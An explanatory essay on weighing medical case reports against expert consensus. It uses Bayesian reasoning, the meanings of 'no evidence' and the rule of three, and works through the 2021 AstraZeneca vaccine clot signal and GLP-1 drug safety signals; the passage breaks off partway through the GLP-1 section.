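# How AI assistants should weigh case reports against consensus when knowledge is still emerging

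## Case reports, consensus and the meanings of "no evidence"

AI assistants answer medical questions from patients and doctors. Many of these questions have settled answers in textbooks and official guidance. It is harder to answer questions about harms and diseases that a few patients or doctors have reported but no official body has confirmed. Knowledge of a new drug or disease often begins with such scattered reports, and the studies that could support or contradict them take months or years. An assistant that has to answer in the meantime needs a way to weigh the reports against what most experts think. Basic probability theory provides one, and it also helps clarify the phrase "there is no evidence", which causes much of the trouble.

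Suppose a woman has taken a new migraine tablet for two months. She reads that doctors at one hospital described three patients who lost the hearing in one ear soon after starting the same tablet, and she asks an AI assistant whether the drug can cause this. A dismissive assistant would answer, "There is no evidence that this medicine causes hearing loss. Regulators have approved it and most patients tolerate it well." A credulous one would answer, "Yes. Doctors have documented that this medicine causes hearing loss, and you should stop taking it." The first assistant ignores the three patients, the second treats them as proof, and neither explains how likely the link is or what anyone has done to check it.

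### Reports, signals and background rates

A case report describes what happened to one patient, and several together form a case series, like the three hospital patients. Neither has a comparison group, which is a weakness because people also lose their hearing without taking the tablet. The relevant comparison is therefore the background rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable people without the suspected cause. Suppose a million people take the tablet, and 1 in 10,000 comparable people lose hearing in one ear each year without it. About 100 users would then lose hearing in a year even if the tablet were harmless, so three reports would be unremarkable. If the background rate were 1 in 10 million, the same three reports would be very hard to attribute to coincidence.

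Drug regulators use the word "signal" for reports that deserve a closer look. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, currently defines a signal in *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) as information that suggests a new and potentially causal link between a treatment and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that is likely enough "to justify verificatory action". This is a fairly low threshold for checking. EMA's guidance page *Signal management* warns that a signal does not directly mean that the medicine caused the event, because an illness or another medicine could also be the cause. An assessment may end in no action, a request for more data, a change to the package leaflet or urgent restrictions. The credulous answer treats a signal as if the investigation had already confirmed it. Later studies confirm some signals and refute others,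 and a signal that nobody has adequately tested stays unresolved.

Consensus means the position that most relevant experts share, or that the responsible official bodies state, at a given date. The date matters because the consensus about a drug's safety in its first year on the market may rest on trials of a few thousand people, whereas the consensus about aspirin rests on more than a century of use. An assistant can reasonably defer to both, but with less confidence in the one about the new drug.

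### How far a report should move belief

Bayes' rule states how much an observation should change a belief. It is easiest to use in terms of odds. Let H be the claim that the tablet causes hearing loss, and let E be the appearance of the three reports. Then:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The formula follows from the ordinary version of the rule, P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E). Dividing this by the same expression for "not H" cancels P(E), the overall probability of seeing such reports, which nobody would know how to estimate directly.

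Suppose the claim had a probability of 1% before the reports, because few drugs of this type damage hearing, and that reports of this quality are 20 times as likely if the tablet does the damage as if it doesn't. The reports then raise the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. The evidence from three patients has made the claim about 17 times as probable, but the odds are still about five to one against it.

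Both inputs are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. The same reports raise a prior of 0.1% to 2% and a prior of 10% to 69%. Two careful doctors can read the same case series and disagree because one knows of a related drug that harms the ear. The likelihood ratio depends on the details of the cases. It rises if a patient's hearing recovered after the patient stopped the tablet and failed again after restarting it, and it falls towards 1 if all three patients were also taking an antibiotic known to damage hearing.

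Further reports multiply the odds again only to the extent that they are independent. If a second hospital, unaware of the first, described its own patients and their cases also had a ratio of 20, the odds would become 400 to 99, a probability of 80%. Reports that arrive after a newspaper story add much less evidence. Publicity draws in cases of ordinary hearing loss whether or not the tablet is to blame, so the extra reports are nearly equally probable under both hypotheses. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024), a review by three drug-company safety specialists, cautions that media attention and lawsuits can stimulate reporting and produce misleading counts.

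### Four meanings of "no evidence"

The dismissive answer began with "there is no evidence", which can mean at least four different things. The woman with the migraine tablet should draw a different conclusion from each.

A speaker who says there is "no evidence" may mean that nobody has looked. The physician Braithwaite (2020) gives some absurd examples in *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, an essay on evidence-based medicine first printed in *JAMA* in 2013. There is no evidence to suggest that ambulances prevent more deaths than taxis among people with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, or that looking both ways before crossing a street saves pedestrians. Both statements are "technically correct" because nobody has run the trials.

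"No evidence" can also mean that researchers did look, but in studies too small or too short to detect the effect. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for officials who must make decisions based on limited research, describes a common mistake, which is to conclude that there was no effect because a study's result missed the conventional 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The cut-off is arbitrary, and a result that misses it may be inconclusive.

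A third speaker means that good studies have tested the claim and found no support for it, so "no evidence" is an understated way of saying the claim is probably false.

The remaining possibility is that evidence exists but is of a kind the speaker discounts. Sotala (2013), in *What we've got here is a failure to communicate scientific evidence*, imagines a layperson who tells a scientist about a new way to lose weight or cure an illness. The scientist replies that there is no scientific evidence for it, meaning roughly that the method may work but the success stories could be coincidence. The scientist has judged the evidence weak but tells the layperson that it does not exist. The dismissive answer about the tablet is probably another example, since the three patients are real and the answer does not count case reports. In terms of Bayes' rule, it replaces a likelihood ratio of 20 with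 a ratio of 1. That is sometimes defensible, but the phrase "no evidence" hides that someone made a judgement.

Braithwaite objects that the phrase is "ambiguous while seeming precise". He counted 3,055 uses of it in the medical database MEDLINE, even though medicine already had ways to make the distinctions it blurred. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades the evidence for preventive care, uses one letter for insufficient evidence, another for proven lack of benefit and a third for close calls. Braithwaite wants doctors to say which of these they mean. Where the evidence is inconclusive, they should say either that nobody knows what is best or that their experience and other knowledge point a certain way. The second option is clearly risky. *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013), a BMJ blog post that reprinted the essay, relays a colleague's retort that the three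 most dangerous words for clinicians are "In my experience". The retort has some force, because a doctor's experience is a case series that nobody has written down. It should be given a likelihood ratio, often a small one, like any other case series.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the same criticism of science journalism in a December 2021 post titled "The Phrase 'No Evidence' Is a Red Flag for Bad Science Communication". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty* quotes his observation that science communicators use the phrase both for claims that are very probably true but that nobody has checked and for claims that hard evidence has shown to be false. Alexander calls this "utterly corrosive" to trust. Readers who take "no evidence" to mean "false" would dismiss some true claims, and after a few of those claims turned out to be true, they would ignore the phrase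 even when it did mean "false".

Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* gives a numerical example. The day after the original post, the *Financial Times* ran a "no evidence" story about whether the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was milder than its predecessor. One study had failed to reject the hypothesis of no difference. On Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, the probability that Omicron was less lethal fell from 72% to 63% when the study came out, then recovered to 80%. The fall took the odds from about 2.6 to about 1.7, so if the study alone caused it, the forecasters were treating the finding as a likelihood ratio of about two thirds. The phrase "no evidence" did not convey that the study counted modestly against the claim, or that later information more than offset it.

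### What people infer from the phrase

*The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health* (Cummings, 2015), a linguist's study, treats the phrase "no evidence" as the premise of an argument from ignorance: there is no evidence that P, therefore P is false. Logicians long classed this argument as a fallacy. Cummings holds that it is reasonable when the body of knowledge on the subject is complete enough that it would include P if P were true ("closure"), and somebody has searched it thoroughly.

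The British epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) failed the test of closure. Diseases of this family can incubate for decades, so human evidence could hardly have appeared in the first years after BSE emerged in 1986, even if BSE was infecting people. In January 1994 the government's Chief Medical Officer, Kenneth Calman, stated that there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. His wording had improved a little by October 1995, when a similar reassurance mentioned the long incubation period and the need to keep watching for years. In March 1996 ministers told Parliament that BSE had passed to people.

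Cummings tested whether the public notices such differences by giving 879 adults aged 18 to 65 a written questionnaire with eight short public-health passages. The passages varied both conditions, and half of them described real episodes. In one invented passage, several thousand people on two continents had taken part in trials of a new asthma drug, and an independent committee had reviewed all the results and concluded that there was no evidence that the drug was unsafe. Respondents said whether the drug was safe ("yes", "no" or "don't know") and explained why. Two easy comprehension questions disguised the study's purpose.

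| Evidence and search described in the passage | Accepted the inference, invented case | Accepted the inference, real case |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence, thorough search | 68.4% (asthma drug) | 71.4% (scrapie, a sheep disease) |
| Complete evidence, limited search | 33% (food additive) | 17.6% (genetically modified food) |
| Incomplete evidence, thorough search | 16.6% (food poisoning) | 25.3% (swine flu vaccine) |
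| Incomplete evidence, limited search | 10.3% (factory effluent) | 20% (BSE) |

Respondents clearly distinguished a thorough search of good evidence from everything else. Cummings concludes that people are "reasonably adept" at telling when the inference holds, and the written explanations support this. One man compared BSE to asbestosis, which can appear 30 years after exposure, and asked how anyone could know the incubation period of a human form so soon. When a passage failed one condition, respondents also became stricter about the other. For example, 40 years of wide use no longer persuaded them that an additive was safe when the scientist vouching for it had not read the literature.

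The finer ordering is less secure. Among the real cases, acceptance was lowest for genetically modified food, although on Cummings's account BSE had the weakest warrant. Distrust of such food may explain this. Earlier beliefs could also account for part of the difference in the statistical test that Cummings reports for closure, which compares the real BSE passage with the invented additive passage, because by the time of the survey the public knew that BSE had infected people. The percentages for accepting and rejecting add up to 100, which suggests that "don't know" counted as rejection.

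A more important limit is that every passage in the experiment included how much evidence existed and how well someone had searched it. The woman who reads "there is no evidence that this medicine causes hearing loss" learns neither. If Cummings is right about people's competence, the remedy is largely to give them that information.

### When silence counts as evidence

Cummings's two conditions can be expressed numerically as detection power, the probability that the studies or monitoring in place would have found an effect of a given size if it existed. Suppose the tablet causes 1 in 10,000 users to lose their hearing, and assume for now that nothing else causes this kind of hearing loss. Each user then has a 0.9999 chance of being unaffected, and the chance that all n users in a study are unaffected is 0.9999ⁿ. For a trial of 3,000 people, this is 0.74, so the detection power is only 26%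 and the trial will most likely find no cases even though the tablet is harmful. For a study of 100,000 people, the chance of finding no cases is about 0.00005.

We can apply Bayes' rule to these figures. If the tablet is harmless, a trial is certain to find no cases, so the likelihood ratio for a trial of 3,000 that finds none is 0.74 ÷ 1. This lowers the probability of harm from the 17% based on the case reports to 13%. The study of 100,000 that found no cases lowers the same 17% to about 1 in 110,000.

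That second figure is too optimistic, because it assumes that the study would have recorded every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who compile studies of harms, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the study could not detect the harm, perhaps because nobody tested hearing or because the damage takes longer than the follow-up to appear. The probability of recording no cases even if the tablet is harmful is then at least 0.05, however many people took part, and the 17% falls to about 1%. As studies get larger, doubts about their methods soon matter more than the number of patients.

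The 1% happens to match the prior, so a speaker who refuses to count case reports at all would give the same figure. Both speakers might say "no evidence", but one is relying on a large study, while the other has ignored three patients.

The background rate can weaken a study even more, because a rare harm is much harder to exclude when it looks like a common complaint than when it is distinctive. Suppose the study and the harm are the same size as before, with the tablet adding 1 case per 10,000 users, but 1 in 1,000 people lose hearing in one ear over the study period anyway. Among 100,000 users, the expected number of cases is 100 if the tablet is harmless and 110 if it is not, and chance alone moves such counts up or down by about 10. If the researchers count exactly 100, the likelihood ratio is 0.63, which is hardly stronger evidence against the harm than finding no cases in the small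 trial from the earlier example.

Hammad and colleagues note that most trials designed to test whether a drug works lack the power to detect harms, so the absence of events in one of them should not be enough to dismiss a safety concern. Recording errors tend to hide harms further. If doctors are equally inconsistent in applying the criteria for liver damage in both arms of a trial, the difference between the arms usually shrinks. Hammad and colleagues also object to calculating a study's power after it is finished, which statisticians have shown to be misleading. This objection does not apply to the calculations above, because they take the harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from the claim being tested, not from the study's own results.

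### The rule of three

Often there is no particular rate to test, and the useful question is how large a harm could have escaped notice. Call the unknown risk p. The chance of no events in n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that still leaves at least a 5% chance of silence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If none of n people has the event, the 95% upper limit on its risk is therefore about 3 in n. The approximation is good even for small groups. With 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

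The statistician James Hanley popularised the rule in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the true rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, so a surgeon with the smallest series could not rule out death or limb loss in about one patient in eight.

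If a trial of 3,000 people finds no cases of the harm, the migraine tablet's risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, ten times the 1-in-10,000 risk in question. A study of 100,000 with no cases lowers that limit to about 1 in 33,000. By the same rule, researchers need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm.

The limit is the highest risk compatible with the data, and it is easy to misuse. An assistant that told the woman her risk "may be 1 in 1,000" would frighten her with a figure that mostly reflects the size of the trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on this situation, warns that such upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends using whatever else is known about the risk, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". The limit also never reaches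 zero, so however many studies are done, anyone can still say that science has "not ruled out" a link.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Feres and Feres (2023) take the title of their editorial on clinical research, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, from a slogan they credit to the astronomer Carl Sagan. They use it to argue against judging a hypothesis before anyone has properly investigated it. The slogan is sound when used this way, because if nobody has looked, a lack of evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so confidence in the claim should not change.

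The slogan is false as a general principle. If finding cases would make a harm more probable, then failing to find them must make it less probable, because finding no cases is less likely if the tablet is harmful than if it is harmless. How much less probable depends on the study. For the trial of 3,000 the likelihood ratio is 0.74 and the slogan is a fair approximation, but for a well-run study of 100,000 it is badly wrong. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, make the point without arithmetic. They argue that an absence of evidence counts when the method of looking is sound and could reasonably be expected to find evidence if the hypothesis were true. One of their examples is Vulcan, a planet supposed to disturb Mercury's orbit, which astronomers rightly gave up on after looking and not finding it. Their other example is more contentious. They conclude that fish feel no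 pain, since fish lack the brain circuits that pain requires in other vertebrates. Critics reply that some other part of the fish brain might serve the same function. The slogan can't settle this dispute, which is about the numerator of the likelihood ratio, that is, how probable it is that a fish in pain would lack those circuits.

Even a well-founded "no evidence" statement applies only to the question that researchers investigated. Cummings's model case of a warranted one comes from a 15-year French study of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which, together with a review of the world literature, found no sign that scrapie passes from sheep to people. British scientists then reasoned from this finding that BSE, a cattle disease, resembled scrapie and so would not infect people either. But the French research, though well able to detect scrapie in humans, had practically no power to detect a disease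 that had only just appeared in British cows. The government's veterinary laboratory reasoned in a similar way when it left cats out of its first BSE transmission experiments because nobody had seen scrapie in a cat in 250 years. In 1990 the veterinary school at Bristol diagnosed a domestic cat with BSE.

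## Blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, 2021

In early 2021 European countries were vaccinating millions of people against COVID-19, partly with a vaccine from the University of Oxford and AstraZeneca. The vaccine uses a modified chimpanzee adenovirus to carry the gene for a coronavirus protein into human cells. The European Union authorised it on 29 January. By mid-March a few dozen recipients had developed unusual blood clots, and regulators had days to judge whether the vaccine was responsible. They did not detect the harm when they first compared the cases with background rates, but they did about a week later, using a narrower comparison.

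### From the first reports to the new label

On 7 March Austria suspended one batch after reports of clots. One patient, a woman in her forties, died with clots in her lungs and several abdominal veins. She also had a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. The combination is odd because people who lack platelets usually bleed. Denmark paused all use of the vaccine on 11 March after a death there, and Norway stopped the same day.

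EMA responded on 11 March with a news update, *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). It reported 30 cases of clotting among close to 5 million vaccinated people in the European Economic Area and said this number was "no higher than the number seen in the general population". It said there was "currently no indication" that vaccination had caused them.

EMA's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) shows how quickly the question then changed. On 13 March, Norway alerted other regulators to three people aged 30 to 49 who had low platelets and clots in the veins that drain the brain, 7 to 10 days after vaccination. On 15 March, the Paul Ehrlich Institute, Germany's vaccine regulator, described six women aged 20 to 49 with the same combination, two of whom had died, and calculated that this was more cases than chance would produce. A day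 later, in *Investigation of COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca and thromboembolic events continues*, EMA acknowledged that some clots had "unusual features such as low numbers of platelets". By 18 March, 17 countries had suspended the vaccine, according to the news site Health Policy Watch.

EMA's safety committee published its preliminary conclusions that day in a further statement, also headed *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). The committee concluded that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots but might be linked to very rare clots with low platelets. A causal link was "not proven, but is possible", and the benefits still outweighed the risks. The committee voted 31 to 1 to add a warning to the product information, advising recipients to seek prompt medical help for a severe or persistent headache or for bruising away from the injection site. A World Health Organization vaccine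 safety subcommittee took much the same position on 19 March.

On 29 March EMA consulted 24 experts, who thought it "extremely likely" that the patients had an antibody described below. One national regulator said the meeting had reached a consensus that the events were strongly related to vaccination. Two days later, in *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*, EMA told the public that a causal link was "not proven, but is possible". EMA had used the same wording on 18 March, when the evidence was much weaker. On 7 April the committee recommended listing clots with low platelets as a very rare side effect.

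Norwegian and German-led teams described the first patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2021. *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia*, a follow-up by the Norwegian team, reports that Norway had given 132,488 first doses, mainly to health workers under 65, and that five previously healthy recipients, about 1 in 26,000, developed severe brain-vein clots with low platelets. A sixth recipient had clots in the abdominal veins. The review *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and the Bridge between First and Fourth Dose* recounts that the German-led paper covered 11 patients, whose complications began 5 to 16 days after vaccination.

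### Observed-to-expected analysis

An observed-to-expected analysis compares the cases counted after an exposure with the number the background rate predicts. The analyst chooses an event and a period of risk, counts the people exposed and looks up the event's background rate. Then:

expected cases = people exposed × yearly background rate × (days at risk ÷ 365)

EMA published enough data to repeat its calculation for brain-vein clots within 14 days. By 7 March about 212,000 people aged 20 to 29 and 2,134,000 aged 30 to 49 had received the vaccine in the European Economic Area. An Italian database gave yearly background rates of 0.64 and 1.80 per 100,000 for these age groups. The expected numbers are therefore:

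- ages 20 to 29: 212,000 × 0.0000064 × 14/365 = 0.05
- ages 30 to 49: 2,134,000 × 0.000018 × 14/365 = 1.47

This gives about 1.5 expected cases in people under 50. The EMA calculated 1.35, probably because some recipients had not yet completed their 14 days. Doctors had reported 12. If 1.35 were the true average, the probability of 12 or more cases would be about 1 in 45 million under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events.

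Chance was therefore not a serious explanation, but the expected number could have been wrong. Women, who get these clots about twice as often as men, had received most of the doses. COVID-19 itself causes clots, so rates from before the pandemic might have been too low. The count of vaccinated people also stopped nine days before the count of reports. Doubling the expected number to 2.7 allows generously for such errors, and the probability of 12 or more cases is still only about 1 in 38,000. The Italian rate for people aged 30 to 49 was already higher than the published estimates for adults that EMA reviewed, 2 to 16 per million a year.

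Publicity alone is unlikely to explain the high number of brain-vein clots reported after vaccination. Reports rose from 18 to 62 in six days, and EMA could not tell how much of the rise came from doctors paying more attention. But more complete reporting can only bring the count up to the number of cases that really occurred, which would be close to the expected number if the vaccine were harmless. For publicity to produce a ninefold excess, doctors would have had to misdiagnose patients or find many mild cases that they normally miss. That is hard to believe of an illness that killed a third of the first 18 patients.

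### Why counting all clots hid the effect

The same method gives a very different result when all types of clot are counted. EMA's background rates for clotting disorders ranged from 40 per 100,000 a year among people in their twenties to 2,056 among those over 80. At these rates, the 5.5 million recipients would be expected to have about 665 cases in 14 days.

| | All clotting disorders, all ages | Brain-vein clots, under 50 |
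|---|---|---|
| People vaccinated by 7 March | 5.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Expected cases in 14 days | about 665 | about 1.4 |
| Typical chance variation | ±26 | ±1.2 |
| Cases reported by 16 March | 191 | 12 |

Even with perfect reporting, ten or eleven extra cases would have been too few to stand out from the normal variation in the larger count. Reporting was also far from complete. AstraZeneca's own analysis found 15 clots in the deep veins, mostly of the legs, where 705 were expected, and 22 clots in the lungs, where 862 were expected. Taken literally, these figures mean that the vaccine prevented about 98% of such clots. A better explanation is that doctors rarely report a common illness in an elderly patient as a suspected side effect. EMA's assessors called the result "reassuring", though they listed several gaps in the analysis. The comparison could hardly have detected a rare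 harm. An assistant that relayed the 11 March statement to a 35-year-old with a severe headache would have given her accurate information about common clots that did not help her judge her own risk.

The cases stood out even more when the definition included low platelets. By 22 March, EMA had reports of 34 brain-vein clots within 14 days of vaccination, 7.7 times the expected number. Eighteen of these came with low platelets, which EMA calculated as 4.1 times the expected number. That ratio is too low because EMA had no background rate for the combination and used the rate for all brain-vein clots instead. If one in ten ordinary brain-vein clots involved low platelets, the expected number would be about 0.4 and the ratio about 40.

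Anyone who defines a category narrowly around the first few patients will find an excess of patients in it. Investigators can guard against this by fixing the definition and checking whether new cases meet it. In this case they did, as national regulators sent EMA eight cases of brain-vein clots that its database search had missed, and seven involved low platelets. However, these regulators were looking for relevant cases, so the eight were not a random sample.

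A country could also miss the pattern. On 16 March Britain knew of four possible cases after 11 million doses, about 0.4 per million, while Norway's rate was almost 40 per million. Norway had vaccinated younger people, and its doctors had recognised the syndrome early. Britain's low figure mostly reflected how little anyone could yet detect. By late September Britain had 421 reports of clots with low platelets, at all sites in the body, and a rate of 15.1 per million first or unknown doses, according to *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*.

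Later studies used medical records, so they did not depend on doctors filing reports. *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Catalonia* found 39 deep-vein clots after a first AstraZeneca dose against 43 expected, and 24 lung clots against 30 expected. The British study, *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2*, found 16 brain-vein clots against 4 expected. It also found more lung clots than expected after both the AstraZeneca and the Pfizer vaccine, so the evidence that the AstraZeneca vaccine does not increase common clots is a little weaker than the evidence that it increases rare ones.

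### What made a few cases strong

The excess of cases was one reason to suspect the vaccine. Details about the patients gave other reasons, and doctors had noticed some of these details before the statistics were clear.

One of EMA's haematologists reviewed the case of a man in his thirties who had aches and fever the day after vaccination. Nine days after the injection he had a headache, very few platelets and a clot in his brain, and he died the next day. The haematologist thought this fitted a known reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents clots. In a small share of patients, heparin binds to platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release, and the immune system makes antibodies against the combination. These antibodies activate platelets, which clump together into clots, and the clumping leaves the patient short of platelets. The reaction typically starts 5 to 10 days after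 the first dose of heparin, about as long as the immune system needs to make antibodies. The median delay among the vaccine patients was nine days.

The vaccine patients had not taken heparin before they fell ill, so the theory's prediction that they would still have antibodies against PF4 could easily have been wrong. The review *Coagulopathies after Vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 May Be Derived from a Combined Effect* reports that all the Norwegian patients had high levels of these antibodies, as did all 28 patients whose blood the German-led team tested. One national regulator told EMA of five suspected cases with negative tests. But coincidence would not explain why so many patients had a rare antibody that accounted for both their clots and their low platelet counts.

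COVID-19 was the main alternative explanation for the clots. Of the 62 patients with clots in the brain's veins by 22 March, 17 had a recorded COVID-19 test, and 16 of those tests were negative. Infection also could not explain why the cases clustered after this vaccine.

The Naranjo scale, which the pharmacologist Cláudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, is a standard tool for judging whether a drug caused a reaction in a single patient. It consists of ten questions, such as whether the event followed the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, whether it returned when the patient took the drug again and whether something else could have caused it. A total of 9 or more means a "definite" reaction, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". A typical patient in mid-March 2021 would score 2 because the clot followed the vaccine, 2 if doctors had excluded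 other causes, and 1 for objective confirmation such as a brain scan. The total would be 5, the minimum for "probable". A woman taking the contraceptive pill, which also causes brain-vein clots, would lose a point on the question about other causes instead of gaining two, so her total would be 2, or "possible".

These scores are low because the scale suits drugs that people take repeatedly. For a daily tablet, the best evidence a single patient can provide is often a symptom that disappears when they stop the drug and returns when they restart it. Nobody can stop a vaccine after the injection, and deliberately giving these patients a second dose would have been reckless. The scale also gives no points for an event's rarity, which was the most informative feature of the clots.

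Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, go further than any scoring system. They accept that anecdotal reports usually need formal verification, but argue that some are conclusive on their own, such as a kidney stone that chemical analysis shows to be made of the patient's medicine. The Incidental Economist's *Stories doctors tell* takes the opposite view, that a case history "cannot carry information about causality" because it never shows what would have happened without the treatment. That is true of a case history alone, but doctors often know from other sources what would have happened. Nobody grows a stone made of a drug they have not taken, so the probability of finding one without the drug is practically zero and the likelihood ratio is enormous. The first clots were weaker evidence than the kidney stone because brain-vein clots also occur naturally,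 but the antibodies brought the evidence much closer to that strength.

Thalidomide shows that a few reports can reveal a drug's harm when the harm is distinctive. Doctors prescribed this sedative from the late 1950s, including for morning sickness. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney independently linked it to babies with missing or severely shortened limbs. McBride's short letter to *The Lancet* reported severe malformations in almost 20% of babies exposed to the drug, compared with about 1.5% normally. The manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in West Germany within two weeks of Lenz's warning. If the drug had instead caused a modest rise in miscarriages, which are common, the two doctors probably wouldn't have noticed.

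### How the vaccine caused the clots

In March 2021 regulators disagreed about which part of the vaccine could be causing the clots. One national authority argued for the adenovirus, because other vaccines produced the same coronavirus protein without the same clots. The EMA's committee found this plausible but doubted that the adenovirus could fully explain them.

Later work supports the adenovirus as the cause. A research letter of May 2024, summarised by Newswise (2024), reported essentially identical antibodies in vaccine patients and in people who had developed the same disorder after a natural adenovirus infection. Wang, Schönborn and colleagues (2026), in *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, then identified the trigger as protein VII, from the core of the adenovirus. They determined the structure of anti-PF4 antibodies from 21 patients and sequenced an antibody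 gene in 100. The patients had one of two versions of this gene, and their antibodies carried the same mutation. This mutation, which arose while their immune cells were refining the response to protein VII, redirected the antibodies to PF4.

Wang and colleagues checked this by reversing the mutation in a harmful antibody. The antibody then preferentially bound the viral protein again and no longer promoted clotting in test tubes or in animals. The disorder requires both an inherited gene version and a chance mutation, which helps explain why so few recipients fell ill. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers pinpoint cause of rare but life-threatening blood clots*, the researchers expect developers can avoid the disorder by changing the viral protein.

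### When a pause is worth its cost

How probable it is that a vaccine causes clots is a separate question from whether to stop using it. Let p be the probability that it does. Let L be the harm that a pause avoids if it does, and C the harm from leaving people unprotected while they wait. The country pays C whatever the truth turns out to be, so a pause is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

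If C is larger than L, even certainty about the side effect does not justify a pause.

In April 2021 the Winton Centre, a risk-communication research group at the University of Cambridge, published estimates for Britain of how many clots the vaccine would cause per 100,000 people and how many intensive-care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks. The thresholds below apply those estimates to a two-week pause, which gives up an eighth of the 16-week benefit. The thresholds are based on the assumptions that a clot is as bad as an intensive-care admission and that, if investigators confirm the link, people get a different vaccine straight after the pause.

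| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented, low infection | Pause if p exceeds | Admissions prevented, high infection | Pause if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 9% | 6.9 | 78% |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 42% | 24.9 | never |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | never | 51.5 | never |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | never | 127.7 | never |

For people in their twenties, the threshold rises from 9% in a quiet period to 78% in a severe wave, so two governments that agreed about the evidence could reasonably act differently. Germany restricted the vaccine mainly to people over 60 at the end of March. Britain offered people under 30 an alternative from 7 April. Denmark, which had few infections and had other vaccines available, stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine a week later. These rough thresholds ignore the infections that vaccination prevents in other people, which makes pausing look too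 attractive. Pausing would also do much more harm in a country with no other vaccine to offer.

A warning does far less harm than a pause in vaccination, so it needs much less certainty. Telling recipients to get help for a severe headache a week after the injection made sense even if the probability of a link was only a few per cent. Doctors also needed to know quickly, because they normally treat clots in the brain's veins with heparin, and EMA's experts advised against using it until tests had ruled out the reaction resembling the one heparin can cause.

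Critics argued that the suspensions caused deaths and damaged confidence. By the Winton Centre's figures, delaying vaccination by two weeks for 100,000 people in their sixties during a severe wave would lead to about 16 more intensive-care admissions and prevent at most 0.2 clots. A YouGov poll in mid-March found that 55% of Germans considered the vaccine unsafe, up from 40% in February, although news of the deaths might have caused much of that increase even without a pause. Defenders reply that regulators did not have these figures in mid-March, and that people would have lost more trust if governments had kept vaccinating and the link had then proved real. The second claim cannot be tested. Their reply is reasonable for younger adults in countries with few infections, but it is a much weaker justification for suspending the vaccine for older people, since the reports of brain-vein clots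 already came almost entirely from people under 60.

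## Two safety signals for Ozempic and related drugs, 2023 to 2026

The vaccine clots were so unusual that regulators connected them with the vaccine within weeks. A suspected side effect is harder to judge when it resembles something many patients would have had anyway. This was true of two suspected side effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists (GLP-1 drugs), which mimic a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and reduces appetite. These drugs include semaglutide (Ozempic and Rybelsus for type 2 diabetes, Wegovy for weight loss) and liraglutide (Victoza for diabetes, Saxenda for weight loss). In 2023 regulators began to investigate whether the drugs cause suicidal thoughts. In 2024 eye specialists in Boston reported that semaglutide users had high rates of a rare injury to the optic nerve. In 2026 the US regulator asked companies to delete a warning about suicidal thoughts and ordered them to add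 one about the eye injury.

### Three reports from Iceland

The first signal started with three patients in Iceland. One had suicidal thoughts after using Ozempic, another had them after Saxenda, and the third had thoughts of self-injury after Saxenda, according to *Risk of suicidal thoughts with popular weight-loss drugs being investigated* (Murez, 2023). EMA's safety committee opened a review in early July. EMA (2023) announced that authorities had found about 150 similar reports, from more than 20 million patient-years of use (a patient-year is one patient taking a medicine for a year).

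The 150 reports amount to less than one per 100,000 patient-years, and suicidal thoughts are much more common than that. About 1% of participants in liraglutide's weight-loss trials had them, whether or not they took the drug, according to the systematic review *Association of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidality*. The reports must have covered a tiny fraction of the suicidal thoughts among users, so their number could not show whether the drugs caused any. The EMA acknowledged that the patients' underlying conditions might be responsible.

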